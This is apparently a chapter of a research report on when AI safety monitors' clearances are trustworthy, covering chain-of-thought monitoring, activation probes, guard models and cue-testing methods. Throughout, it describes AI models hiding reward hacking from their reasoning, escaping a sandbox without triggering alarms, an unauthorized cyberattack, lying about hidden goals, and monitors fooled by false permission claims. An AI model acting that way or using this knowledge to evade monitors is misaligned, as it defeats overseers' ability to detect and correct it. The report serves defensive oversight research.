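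## Whether a model's reasoning or internal activity can support a clearance

The user's request and the delete command don't show whether the agent in the folder example knew what it was deleting. The agent's chain of thought might. Before issuing the command, the agent could have written that every file in "old" has a newer copy, or that the folder holds the only copy of the accounts. A probe might detect the same knowledge in the agent's activations even if the agent wrote nothing. A monitor can also explain its verdict in writing. This gives a reviewer something to check but, unlike the agent's reasoning and activations, adds no information about the agent.

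### Why silence proves less than an admission

Suppose a monitor reads the chain of thought and flags a run if it finds a plan to do something forbidden. Let *w* be the share of harmful runs in which the agent writes the plan down, and *r* the share of written plans that the monitor recognizes. The miss rate is then

$$
m = 1 - w\,r
$$

In a hypothetical case, agents write down 60% of their harmful plans (*w* = 0.6), and the monitor recognizes 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 0.54/0.01, or 54. A clearance multiplies them by 0.46/0.99, which cuts them only to a little under half. A written admission is strong evidence, even though agents often don't make one, because harmless runs rarely contain one. The absence of an admission is strong evidence only if *w* is close to 1. If agents wrote down every harmful plan, a clearance from the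 same monitor would cut the odds to about a tenth.

*w* might be close to 1 for some plans because many language models can do only a limited amount of computation for each word they produce. To solve a longer problem, such a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a complicated attack would leave traces in the text. But deleting a folder while knowing what it contains takes no long calculation, so an agent's failure to mention the accounts is weak evidence that it didn't know about them. The absence of tracks at Stephens's cabin is likewise informative only if snow covers every path to the door.

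### The case for reading the reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models that reason in human language give overseers an unusual chance to detect an intent to misbehave. They recommend investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warn that it misses some misbehavior and that developers could easily lose it.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) had already provided experimental support. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A monitor that read o3-mini's chain of thought could catch reward hacking far more effectively than one that received only actions and outputs. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, so it didn't have to be as capable as the model it was monitoring.

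In 2026 an OpenAI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. That is the company's own judgment after the fact. Like the o3-mini experiment, it is better evidence for trusting flags than for trusting clearances, because the model's reasoning contained something for a monitor to find.

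Monitoring actions alone isn't a safe substitute. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

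### Models that need to write less

The argument that models must write out their reasoning to solve hard problems weakens as they solve harder problems without writing. AISI tested this with mathematics problems. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when told to, but not how often they hide something unprompted.

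Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI studied how developers build models and similarly expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better text prediction and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

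Developers can overlook such changes. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its chain of thought better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect reasoning that looks innocent without being reliable. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) considers an agent that training rewards for finishing a task and penalizes for violations that an imperfect monitor detects. If *G* is the extra reward from breaking a rule, *q* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty, training favors breaking the rule whenever

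$$
G > q\,P
$$

Training can favor reasoning that concludes "this case is an exception", even if nobody grades the reasoning, because that conclusion leads to the rewarded action. A monitor looking for an admission would then find a justification instead. The paper derives this from incentives and does not measure how often it happens.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Google has published figures on how training can make a lack of warning signs in a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's safety work on its new model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. In the passage that Cheng quotes, Google explains that this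 run was not part of any production model. The result is therefore evidence about the training method, not about how Argon reasons.

During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. An operator who read only the reasoning would have taken this for progress. Meanwhile, features indicating shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

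Those percentages are miss rates for an ideal monitor that recognizes every mention of a shortcut. If it rarely flags honest solutions, a clearance cut the odds of a shortcut to about a ninth of their prior value at the beginning of the run but only to a little over a third at the end, even though the monitor could have stayed the same. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

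That precaution may not be enough. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which a model was penalized only for what appeared in its final output. When the penalty was for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, the model's reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. The settings were artificial, and Google's comparison run didn't show the same decline, so it is unclear how much this happens in ordinary training.

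Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that developers can reverse some of the damage. They add a training stage that rewards mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The stage uses no monitor or labels, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They tried it on three models with degraded reasoning, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. But reasoning that predicts the output well can still fail to support a clearance. An agent's reasoning could predict perfectly that it will delete "old" and still omit the accounts, because the command is the same whether or not the agent knows about them.

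### Faithful reasoning and detectable harm

A monitor that relies on a chain of thought needs the text to reflect the computation behind the action, and it needs to recognize harm in the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call these properties faithfulness and monitorability. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, they use two case studies to show that evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

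In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B analyzed code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so the written step had some connection to the computation. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. The jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

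Across three models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, DeepSeek-14B argued that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. All three jurors accepted this, but that overflow can't happen because the functions that measure and copy the text stop at the same character. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was feasible. A monitor can therefore have all the evidence and still clear an item because the argument sounds competent.

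The second case study had the opposite result. The researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the effect, so the researchers did not establish that the reasoning was faithful. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so reading the reasoning had no demonstrated benefit there.

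Other work, including Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), confirms that plausible reasoning can mislead. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of those invalid derivations had correct grammar and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The models had learned from valid examples and had no incentive to hide anything. The study shows that a right answer and tidy steps don't prove that the steps produced the answer, though it doesn't test whether the text reflects the internal computation.

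Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should list each link the claim depends on and mark it as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the deleted folder, the clearance might read, "The agent's reasoning contains no sign that it knew about the accounts." A reviewer can check that against the text. But the clearance also depends on the agent having been likely to write about the accounts if it had known about them, and that link would have to be marked as assumed.

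Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the measurements that would replace such assumptions. They list five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring and an indicator for each:

| Condition | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex work | Architecture details, and access to the raw reasoning for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score |
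| The reasoning matches the computation | Results on tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The share of harmful behavior that evades it |
| Reading the reasoning helps | The gap between monitors with and without access to it |

They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none discloses all five indicators, though at least one developer has reported each. OpenAI has acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Architecture matters most for interpreting reasoning that shows nothing wrong. Some media reports suggested that Astra runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more work before writing anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed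 this, so outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's planning has to appear in words.

### Reading the activations instead

Auto mode ignores the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't talk the monitor into an approval, and a probe offers another way to keep persuasive text from swaying the verdict. Hollinsworth and colleagues apply their probes for false statements to an agent by inserting a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No." on the agent's behalf, and the probe scores how much the activations resemble those of a model telling a lie. They do the same with "Yes." and subtract one score from the other, which cancels the effect of anything in the context that raises both. A clearance means that the probe didn't register the denial as a lie.

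In 14 simulated scenarios, the best probe ranked a random harmful step above a random harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only actions. On a second benchmark, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The margins are small, but probes take far less compute to run. The comparison leaves out monitors that read the chain of thought. The agents were following instructions to pursue a hidden task, so they presumably knew what they were concealing. On the second benchmark, the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, and an operator who doesn't know what to expect may not be able to ask such a precise question.

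The strongest argument for using activations comes from cases where no transcript can show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though one of them does have it. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts shows which model is lying. A text monitor would therefore clear the lie as often as the honest denial, and its clearance would be no evidence that a model was honest. The activation probe caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%, so its clearance cut the odds that a model was lying to about a sixteenth of what they had been (0.06/0.97).

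The probe can support the finding that an agent isn't lying in answer to a particular question, but someone still has to establish that the action is harmless or permitted. If the agent never opened "old", it could sincerely believe that the files are worthless, and its denial of wrongdoing would pass as honest. The researchers also exclude misleading statements that are literally true. There is some doubt about whether the probe works in unfamiliar settings too. The training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, but most are artificial, only 5.5% include written reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all of them.

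### When a truth probe follows the answer

A probe also needs the right training examples, or it may measure something other than what its name suggests. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a simple game. A model's instructions contain a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the secret value from the model's activations.

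On ally trials, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. A probe trained only on these trials has no way to learn which of the two it should track. On rival trials they are always opposite, so if *A* is the probability that the probe ranks a random trial with the higher label above one with the lower label,

$$
A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1
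$$

One version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied on every rival trial. The probe trained on ally trials scored 0.6% as a truth detector on this model's rival trials, and therefore 99.4% as a detector of the prescribed answer. A monitor that compared this probe's reading with the model's answer would tend to find that they agreed when the model was lying. Since the model always gave the prescribed answer, the experiment can't show whether the probe tracked the instructions or the output. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials, scored 100% on the same activations, so the true value could still be decoded from them.

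Testing on more well-behaved runs won't expose the fault. With one set of instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both scored 100% on new ally trials, but on rival trials one scored 8.0% and the other 98.6%. Training only on well-behaved runs doesn't always fail, though. For two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, probes trained on ally trials scored 81.5% and 96.9%.

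The remedy resembles near-miss examples, because the training data must include cases where truth and expected behavior differ. FIBS partly does this by pairing truthful and untruthful answers with follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?", so that "Yes" and "No" can each be honest or a lie. Jayabahu's evidence comes from a single game with one-character answers. The model's instructions stated the secret value, so the successful probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the better mix may not explain all of the improvement.

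### Does a guard's own reasoning help?

A guard model that writes out its reasoning appears to give the reviewer a ground for its verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether the reasoning makes the verdict more accurate. It used the training set of GuardReasoner, which has 127,465 examples, each with a label and a written justification. Some guards learned to write the justification before the label, and others learned to give only the label. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over tasks of judging prompts, responses and refusals.

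| Underlying model | Parameters | With reasoning | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

LeanGuard reads the whole text once and outputs its labels directly. The released GuardReasoner models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, scored 82.05 and 82.50, so LeanGuard matched them with roughly a hundredth of the compute. LeanGuard is built on a newer model, which may account for some of its score. The Llama row is a cleaner test because only the reasoning differs, and it made no measurable difference.

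Na suspects that the verdict is usually settled before the guard starts to write its reasoning. When the guard regenerated its reasoning from scratch, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A probe trained on the guard's internal state at the verdict also gave nearly the same reading early in the reasoning.

A short argument from probability explains why no explanation can add evidence about the item. If *X* is the text that the guard reads, *R* its reasoning and *Y* the true label, the guard produces *R* from *X* alone. Therefore

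$$
P(Y\mid X,R)=P(Y\mid X)
$$

Reasoning can still make a difficult judgment easier to compute, just as written working helps with long division. Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and LeanGuard reads at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Judging whether a user's request from an hour ago covers an agent's latest command could be harder. Na's result covers only guards trained to imitate written justifications, not general models that reason at length when they judge. For short texts, however, a reviewer shouldn't trust a clearance more because it comes with a justification. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, refusals flipped GuardReasoner's verdicts despite its written reasoning.

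### Monitors that must quote their evidence

Explanations might be more useful if the monitor had to quote the transcript. It could be required to give one quotation as evidence of guilt, such as the delete command, and one as evidence of innocence, such as "I have a backup." Software could check that both appear in the transcript and refuse any clearance without the second, which would partly enforce default deny. If the monitor had cleared the deletion because of the words "tidy up", a reviewer could see that in seconds.

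No published test appears to have measured whether asking for evidence on both sides improves accuracy. The closest result comes from Li, Ma and colleagues, who gave their lenient jury a stricter rubric that required quoted code for each condition of a vulnerability. The jury then labeled almost none of the analyses correct. Its errors shifted from accepting wrong analyses to rejecting correct ones, much as they would with a stricter threshold.

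Monitors often find the relevant passage but misjudge it. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive monitors on 1,037 attacks that others had refined to escape detection. The monitors first select suspicious parts of a run and then score only those parts, which amounts to quoting evidence for guilt. In 273 of 1,200 failures, the monitor described the harmful behavior in full and then accepted a false innocent account of it. A monitor required to quote evidence for innocence might well quote that false account, and the software would confirm the quotation because the words are in the transcript.

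Ben-Levi and colleagues got better results by adding facts from outside the monitor. Programs traced which earlier step had created each file, scanned for known dangerous patterns and compared each effect with a list of operations that the task allowed. With these facts, the monitors caught 63 of the 273 attacks they had previously excused, and between 21% and 32% of each type of failure. All six monitors became better at ranking attacks above harmless runs. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, because the monitors without them used the same two steps and nearly the same instructions.

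### An experiment that could decide

Whether a chain of thought can support a clearance depends on how often agents do harm without writing anything that reveals it. An experimenter could collect harmful actions that agents took without being told to, match them with similar harmless ones, and show one monitor the actions alone and another the actions with the reasoning. Comparing the monitors at the same false-alarm rate would show how much the reasoning reduces misses. The experimenter should then make the agents repeat the tasks with written reasoning switched off, to see which harmful actions they can still carry out. If the absence of incriminating reasoning is good evidence only against harmful actions that agents can't carry out without written reasoning, operators could rely on it to rule out complicated plans but not a simple deletion.

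The same runs could test activations, provided the probe is trained on both honest and dishonest behavior and then left unchanged. Some agents should be mistaken rather than dishonest, to measure how much harm is missed when an agent sincerely denies causing it. To test explanations, one monitor could judge every run four times: with a bare verdict, with free reasoning, with quotations supporting guilt, and with quotations supporting both guilt and innocence. These conditions also need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because otherwise a monitor that only became stricter would look more accurate.

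The main obstacle is the shortage of harmful runs. With as few as Anthropic had for auto mode, a drop from nine misses to five could easily be luck.

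## Whether tests can show what a clearance rests on

Harmful runs by real agents are rare, but a developer can make many test items by editing existing ones. Editing also lets the developer change one feature of an item without changing the harm, which is necessary to find out which features a monitor uses.

An ordinary accuracy test can't show what a clearance rests on if a cue such as a refusal nearly always matches the label in the test set. This is usually the case when the test set comes from the same source as the training data. A guard that only looks for refusals then scores almost the same as one that judges the content correctly.

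Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how misleading the score can be. They trained probes on the activations of seven language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On new requests from the same collections, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On harmful requests from two other collections, they detected between 0% and 43%. One probe, on the larger of two Gemma models, was 99.4% accurate on the original collections but missed every harmful request in one of the new ones. It cleared only 90% of harmless requests from a new source, so on these new requests its clearance was no evidence of safety.

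The researchers also trained simple models that used only counts of words and short phrases. These models were right 84% to 100% of the time on the familiar collections, and usually more than 95%. If word counts are nearly enough to pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a probe detects anything more than vocabulary. Any developer can run this check on their own test set in a few minutes.

### Four cells and a control

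A better test varies the harm and the cue separately. The table shows what a sound monitor does in each of the four cells.

| | Cue absent | Cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Flags the item | Flags it just as often |
| No harmful content | Clears the item | Clears it just as often |

To fill the cells, the developer chooses a cue, such as a refusal sentence, and collects harmful and harmless responses without it. The developer then makes a second version of each response with the cue added. People who haven't seen the monitor's verdicts check that adding the cue didn't change the correct label. Finally, the developer runs the monitor on every version at its deployment threshold.

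A benign shortcut appears in the top right cell as harmful items that the monitor clears when the cue is present. The bottom row matters because a monitor can also treat the cue as suspicious. It would then flag more of the harmful items that carry the cue, and a developer who tested only those would mistake this for better detection.

Adding any sentence makes a text longer and dilutes the harmful part, which can change verdicts. The developer therefore needs a third version of each item, with a neutral sentence of similar length in place of the cue. The effect of the cue is the difference in verdicts between these two versions. Without this control, Feng and colleagues would have wrongly blamed refusals for most of the flipped verdicts in two of their nine guards.

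Adding a cue to harmful items shows whether the cue can outweigh signs of harm. To test whether the monitor's everyday clearances need the cue, the developer can remove it from harmless items that already have it. The two tests can give different results, as they did with the skin-lesion classifier, where adding colored patches changed far more verdicts than removing them.

### What a large difference proves

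In an invented example, a monitor clears 40 of 400 harmful items that lack the cue and 120 of 400 that contain it, so its miss rates are 10% and 30%. If it clears 98% of harmless items with or without the cue, a clearance cuts the odds of harm to about a tenth of their prior value for items without the cue, but only to a little under a third for items with it.

A two-proportion *z*-test shows whether chance could explain the difference. It divides the difference by the amount that two such groups would typically differ if their true miss rates were equal. Together the groups have 160 misses in 800 items, or 20%, so

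$$
z=\frac{0.30-0.10}{\sqrt{0.20\times0.80\times\left(\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{400}\right)}}\approx 7.1
$$

A value above 2 is unusual, and one this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred billion tests. The 95% interval for the difference is about 15 to 25 points.

This rules out luck in the choice of items, as long as they are independent, but it doesn't prove that the cue caused the misses. If the developer found the second 400 items rather than making them, those items may differ in other ways. For example, harmful responses that contain a refusal may come from more cautious models and give fewer usable details, which would make the harm harder to recognize. Assigning the cue to items at random removes this explanation.

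Even then, part of the effect might come from adding any sentence at all. If the monitor clears 52 of another 400 items with a neutral sentence added, or 13%, then 3 of the 20 points are not due to the cue.

The developer can do better still by using the same 400 items with and without the cue. The formula above no longer applies, because the two sets of verdicts aren't independent, but the developer can count the verdicts that changed. If 85 items went from flagged to cleared and 5 went the other way, misses still rise from 40 to 120. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed verdicts, gives (85 − 5)/√90, or about 8.4.

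A test can find no difference even when the cue has an effect. If each group of 400 has 40 misses, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates extends about 4 percentage points in each direction, so the cue could be raising the miss rate from 10% to 13% without the test detecting it.

### Letting a program look for cues

Someone has to think of a cue before testing it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a rule a program can check, such as whether a sentence contains "no" or "never". The program keeps patterns that are associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.

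For each remaining pattern, UNMASK selects examples that have the pattern but not its usual label. For a benign cue, these would be the harmful items that contain it. UNMASK then uses a two-proportion *z*-test to compare how often the classifier gives the usual label to these examples and to examples without the pattern.

UNMASK uses the *z*-test only to choose which patterns to examine further. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. UNMASK uses the rule to confirm that the pattern is gone and a second language model to check the label. It counts the pattern as a confirmed cue if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

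The main experiment used two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten cues passed the *z*-test for both classifiers. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so a developer using only the *z*-test would have been wrong about up to four of RoBERTa's ten. The cue with the strongest link to a label in the data failed the rewriting test for both classifiers. That failure is weak evidence, though, because the test had only 27 examples of the cue and the average drop in probability was about 7 points.

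On a collection of online comments, the rewriting test confirmed all ten cues for toxicity. Removing names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's estimated probability that a comment was toxic by about 52 percentage points. Since these cues point toward harm, their absence counts toward a clearance, so a toxic comment that names no group may be more likely to be cleared.

The search can also find cues that nobody suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on RewardBench 2, which contains answers that people preferred or rejected. Among the safety questions, the program found that apologetic refusals predicted the label without exception, although nobody had told it to look for refusals. They tested no model on these data, so this shows only that the data contain a shortcut that a model could learn.

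### Taking the permission away

A clearance based on positive evidence needs another test. The developer takes an action that the monitor clears, removes the permission and keeps everything else the same. In the folder example, the developer would remove the user's message "Delete the folder called old, I have a backup" but keep the request to tidy up and the delete command. The monitor should no longer clear the action. If it still does, the clearance didn't rest on the permission.

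Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built a benchmark on this principle. Each of its fifty scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence permits the operation in two of them but not in the other two, for example because someone has revoked the permission. Three security experts independently labeled all 200 contexts and agreed on 186.

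In the tests, Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The odds that an operation was forbidden were therefore only a tenth lower after Qwen3Guard cleared it. The researchers included this guard, which looks for harmful content, as a control, so the result mainly shows that content guards can't replace permission checks. Two systems that received the authorization policy, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly.

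Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard differed on a harder set of 1,215 requests taken from public examples for access-control software. Qwen3.5-27B approved one of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 10 of the 767 permitted ones. Safeguard approved 12 and wrongly denied 174. The forbidden request that Qwen3.5-27B approved came from a user who owned a document and asked to view the folder containing it, though the policy gave him no right to the folder.

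A withdrawn clearance counts as a success only if the monitor reached a verdict. In one run, Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy requirements and the evidence along with its decision. The system blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 of these cases only because it couldn't parse the model's reply. It also let through just 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the software forced replies into a valid format, the model still let no forbidden operations through and allowed 71 of the permitted ones. A developer therefore has to test the permitted version of each action too, and count unreadable replies separately from denials.

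*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also changed one fact at a time, in 300 pairs of safe and unsafe cases. In 75 of the pairs, that fact was whether an authorization record covered the action. A perfect judge would block every unsafe version and no safe one, a difference of 100 percentage points. For the six models tested, the difference was between 37.5 and 69.2 points on these pairs, and between 84 and 95 points when the changed fact was an explicit rule allowing or forbidding the action. The models were evidently worse at working out whether a record covers an action than at applying a stated rule.

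The test also has to use the task the model will perform in practice. When asked for a verdict, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked actions 60 percentage points more often if they lacked authorization. When asked what to do next as an agent, it chose the action almost equally often with and without authorization, with a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. A good result as a judge is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent, and the reverse may also be true.

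The developer also needs a third version in which an unsupported claim of permission replaces the permission, because removing a permission doesn't test whether the monitor can recognize a false one. Hu added an unsupported claim of authorization to 250 unsafe agent actions from the benchmark ATBench. The average approval rate across nine models rose from 53.0% to 73.5%, close to the 76.4% for claims labeled as verified. A monitor that passes the removal test but approves actions because of unsupported claims is responding to the wording of a permission.

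### What false alarms on harmless look-alikes reveal

False alarms can help show what a clearance rests on. If a monitor flags a harmless item that merely resembles harmful ones, the resemblance must be enough to trigger a flag, and the monitor may clear harmful items that lack it. Harmless look-alikes are also easier to produce than harmful items, and safer to share.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in requests while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these now harmless requests. After GPT-4o reworded the same requests, the probes cleared 83% to 100% of them. The phrasing had therefore caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

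These results help explain why the same kind of probe missed most harmful requests from other collections, which were phrased differently. The information needed for a better judgment was available, since three of the underlying models correctly identified at least 96.5% of harmful requests, and almost never flagged a harmless one, when Wang and colleagues asked them directly. GPT-4o may have left some of the edited requests harmful, which would make a few of the probes' flags correct, but this would hardly account for how often the probes flagged those requests.

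Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, stress-tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model produce false or misleading statements without trying to fool anyone. In separate tests, it completed statements sarcastically, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and played an actor rehearsing a student's invented excuse for late homework. On these tests, the probes flagged 87% to 100% of the honest responses as deceptive.

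Both probes had lower false-alarm rates, below 36%, when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, so deceptive content in the conversation didn't always trigger them. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of responses and the one trained on instructions to lie or be honest flagged 4%. The training data apparently determined which features each probe detected. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or deception as a topic rather than to an intent to deceive. They don't extend the conclusion to other probes, although *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also reports that a deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

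All of these stress-test items are honest, so they fill only the bottom row of the two-by-two table. If a probe depends on dramatic framing, it should miss lies told without it. Testing this prediction requires a set of such lies.

### Cues that nobody proposed

A monitor can pass every cue test and still rely on a cue the tests don't cover. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. The researchers tested probes on true answers that a model gave as a normal assistant and false answers that it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most of the earlier probes did well at first, but the instruction to play a character was enough to identify the false answers. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, several probes did worse than chance.

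To find out why, they built three tests that separated truth from a cue the probes might be tracking. In one, the model had to answer an arithmetic question in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, so they were apparently tracking whether an answer followed instructions. The other two cues were how likely the model was to give an answer and whether the character it was playing believed it.

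One earlier probe, which reads the model's activations at its reply to the question "Did you lie?", was nearly perfect on all three tests with Gemma 4. But when true and false answers followed the same character instruction, it ranked a random true answer above a random false one only 17% of the time. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other cues remain to be found. If a developer had published only the three cue tests, the probe would have looked excellent despite this failure.

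Automatic searches are also limited in what they can find. UNMASK finds only patterns that fit into a short rule, so it can't detect a cue such as a scholarly tone. Combinations of cues are also hard to test because there are so many. Ten cues that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and testing each one with both harmful and harmless items would take 2,048 test conditions.

One alternative is to remove every cue in the text at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then used a hint to push it toward a different answer, and discarded responses that mentioned the answer key. Nothing in the remaining transcripts shows whether the model believes its answer, so a probe that passes this test can't be relying on wording. It could still rely on something else in the activations, such as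 a trace of the pressure from the hint. The method also works only for hidden facts such as belief, and not for cases like a harmful recipe, where the evidence of harm is in the text itself.

### When the edit or the judge is wrong

Every result so far depends on the edited items having the right labels. If the developer adds "I have a backup" to a request to delete a folder, the sentence may be a cue or a real reason to clear the deletion. Removing an insult from a toxic comment can make it harmless, in which case a lower score is correct. A person who reviewed 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits found that 94 had kept their label. In *SameFact*, two reviewers both approved 105 of 120 pairs on all five criteria. Error rates of this size could explain a difference of 5 points but not one of 50.

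Published benchmarks have this problem too. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, whose developers report 97.1% agreement between its automated judge and people. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that the model was supposed to be lying about, so a model that gave the expected "deceptive" answer could have been sincere. In one version, the model was asked for proof of a donation but was not told that nobody had donated anything.

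It is a particularly serious mistake to let the guard under test decide whether an edited item is still harmful. In the invented example, the guard cleared 120 of the 400 harmful items with the cue. If the developer used the guard's own score as the check, they would discard those 120 as "no longer harmful". The test would then exclude every item on which the cue had worked, so the measured miss rate on the remaining 280 would be zero. A second guard trained on similar data could make the same mistake on many of the same items.

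An independent model is a better judge than the guard itself, but the choice of model still matters. Gupta and colleagues had two models score the same set of responses for misalignment. The share of misaligned responses ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the model and on whether scores exactly at the threshold counted. People should therefore label at least a sample of the edited items without seeing any model's verdict.

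### What a developer would have to publish

A single miss rate isn't enough for an outsider to tell what a clearance rests on. The developer would have to publish the number of items and the number of clearances in each of the four cells, along with the results for neutral insertions. It should list the cues that had no effect as well as those that worked, because the successes alone don't show how widely it searched. The outsider also needs to know the threshold, the version of the monitor and exactly what input the monitor receives. A monitor that never gets the user's messages, for example, can't base a clearance on the user's permission.

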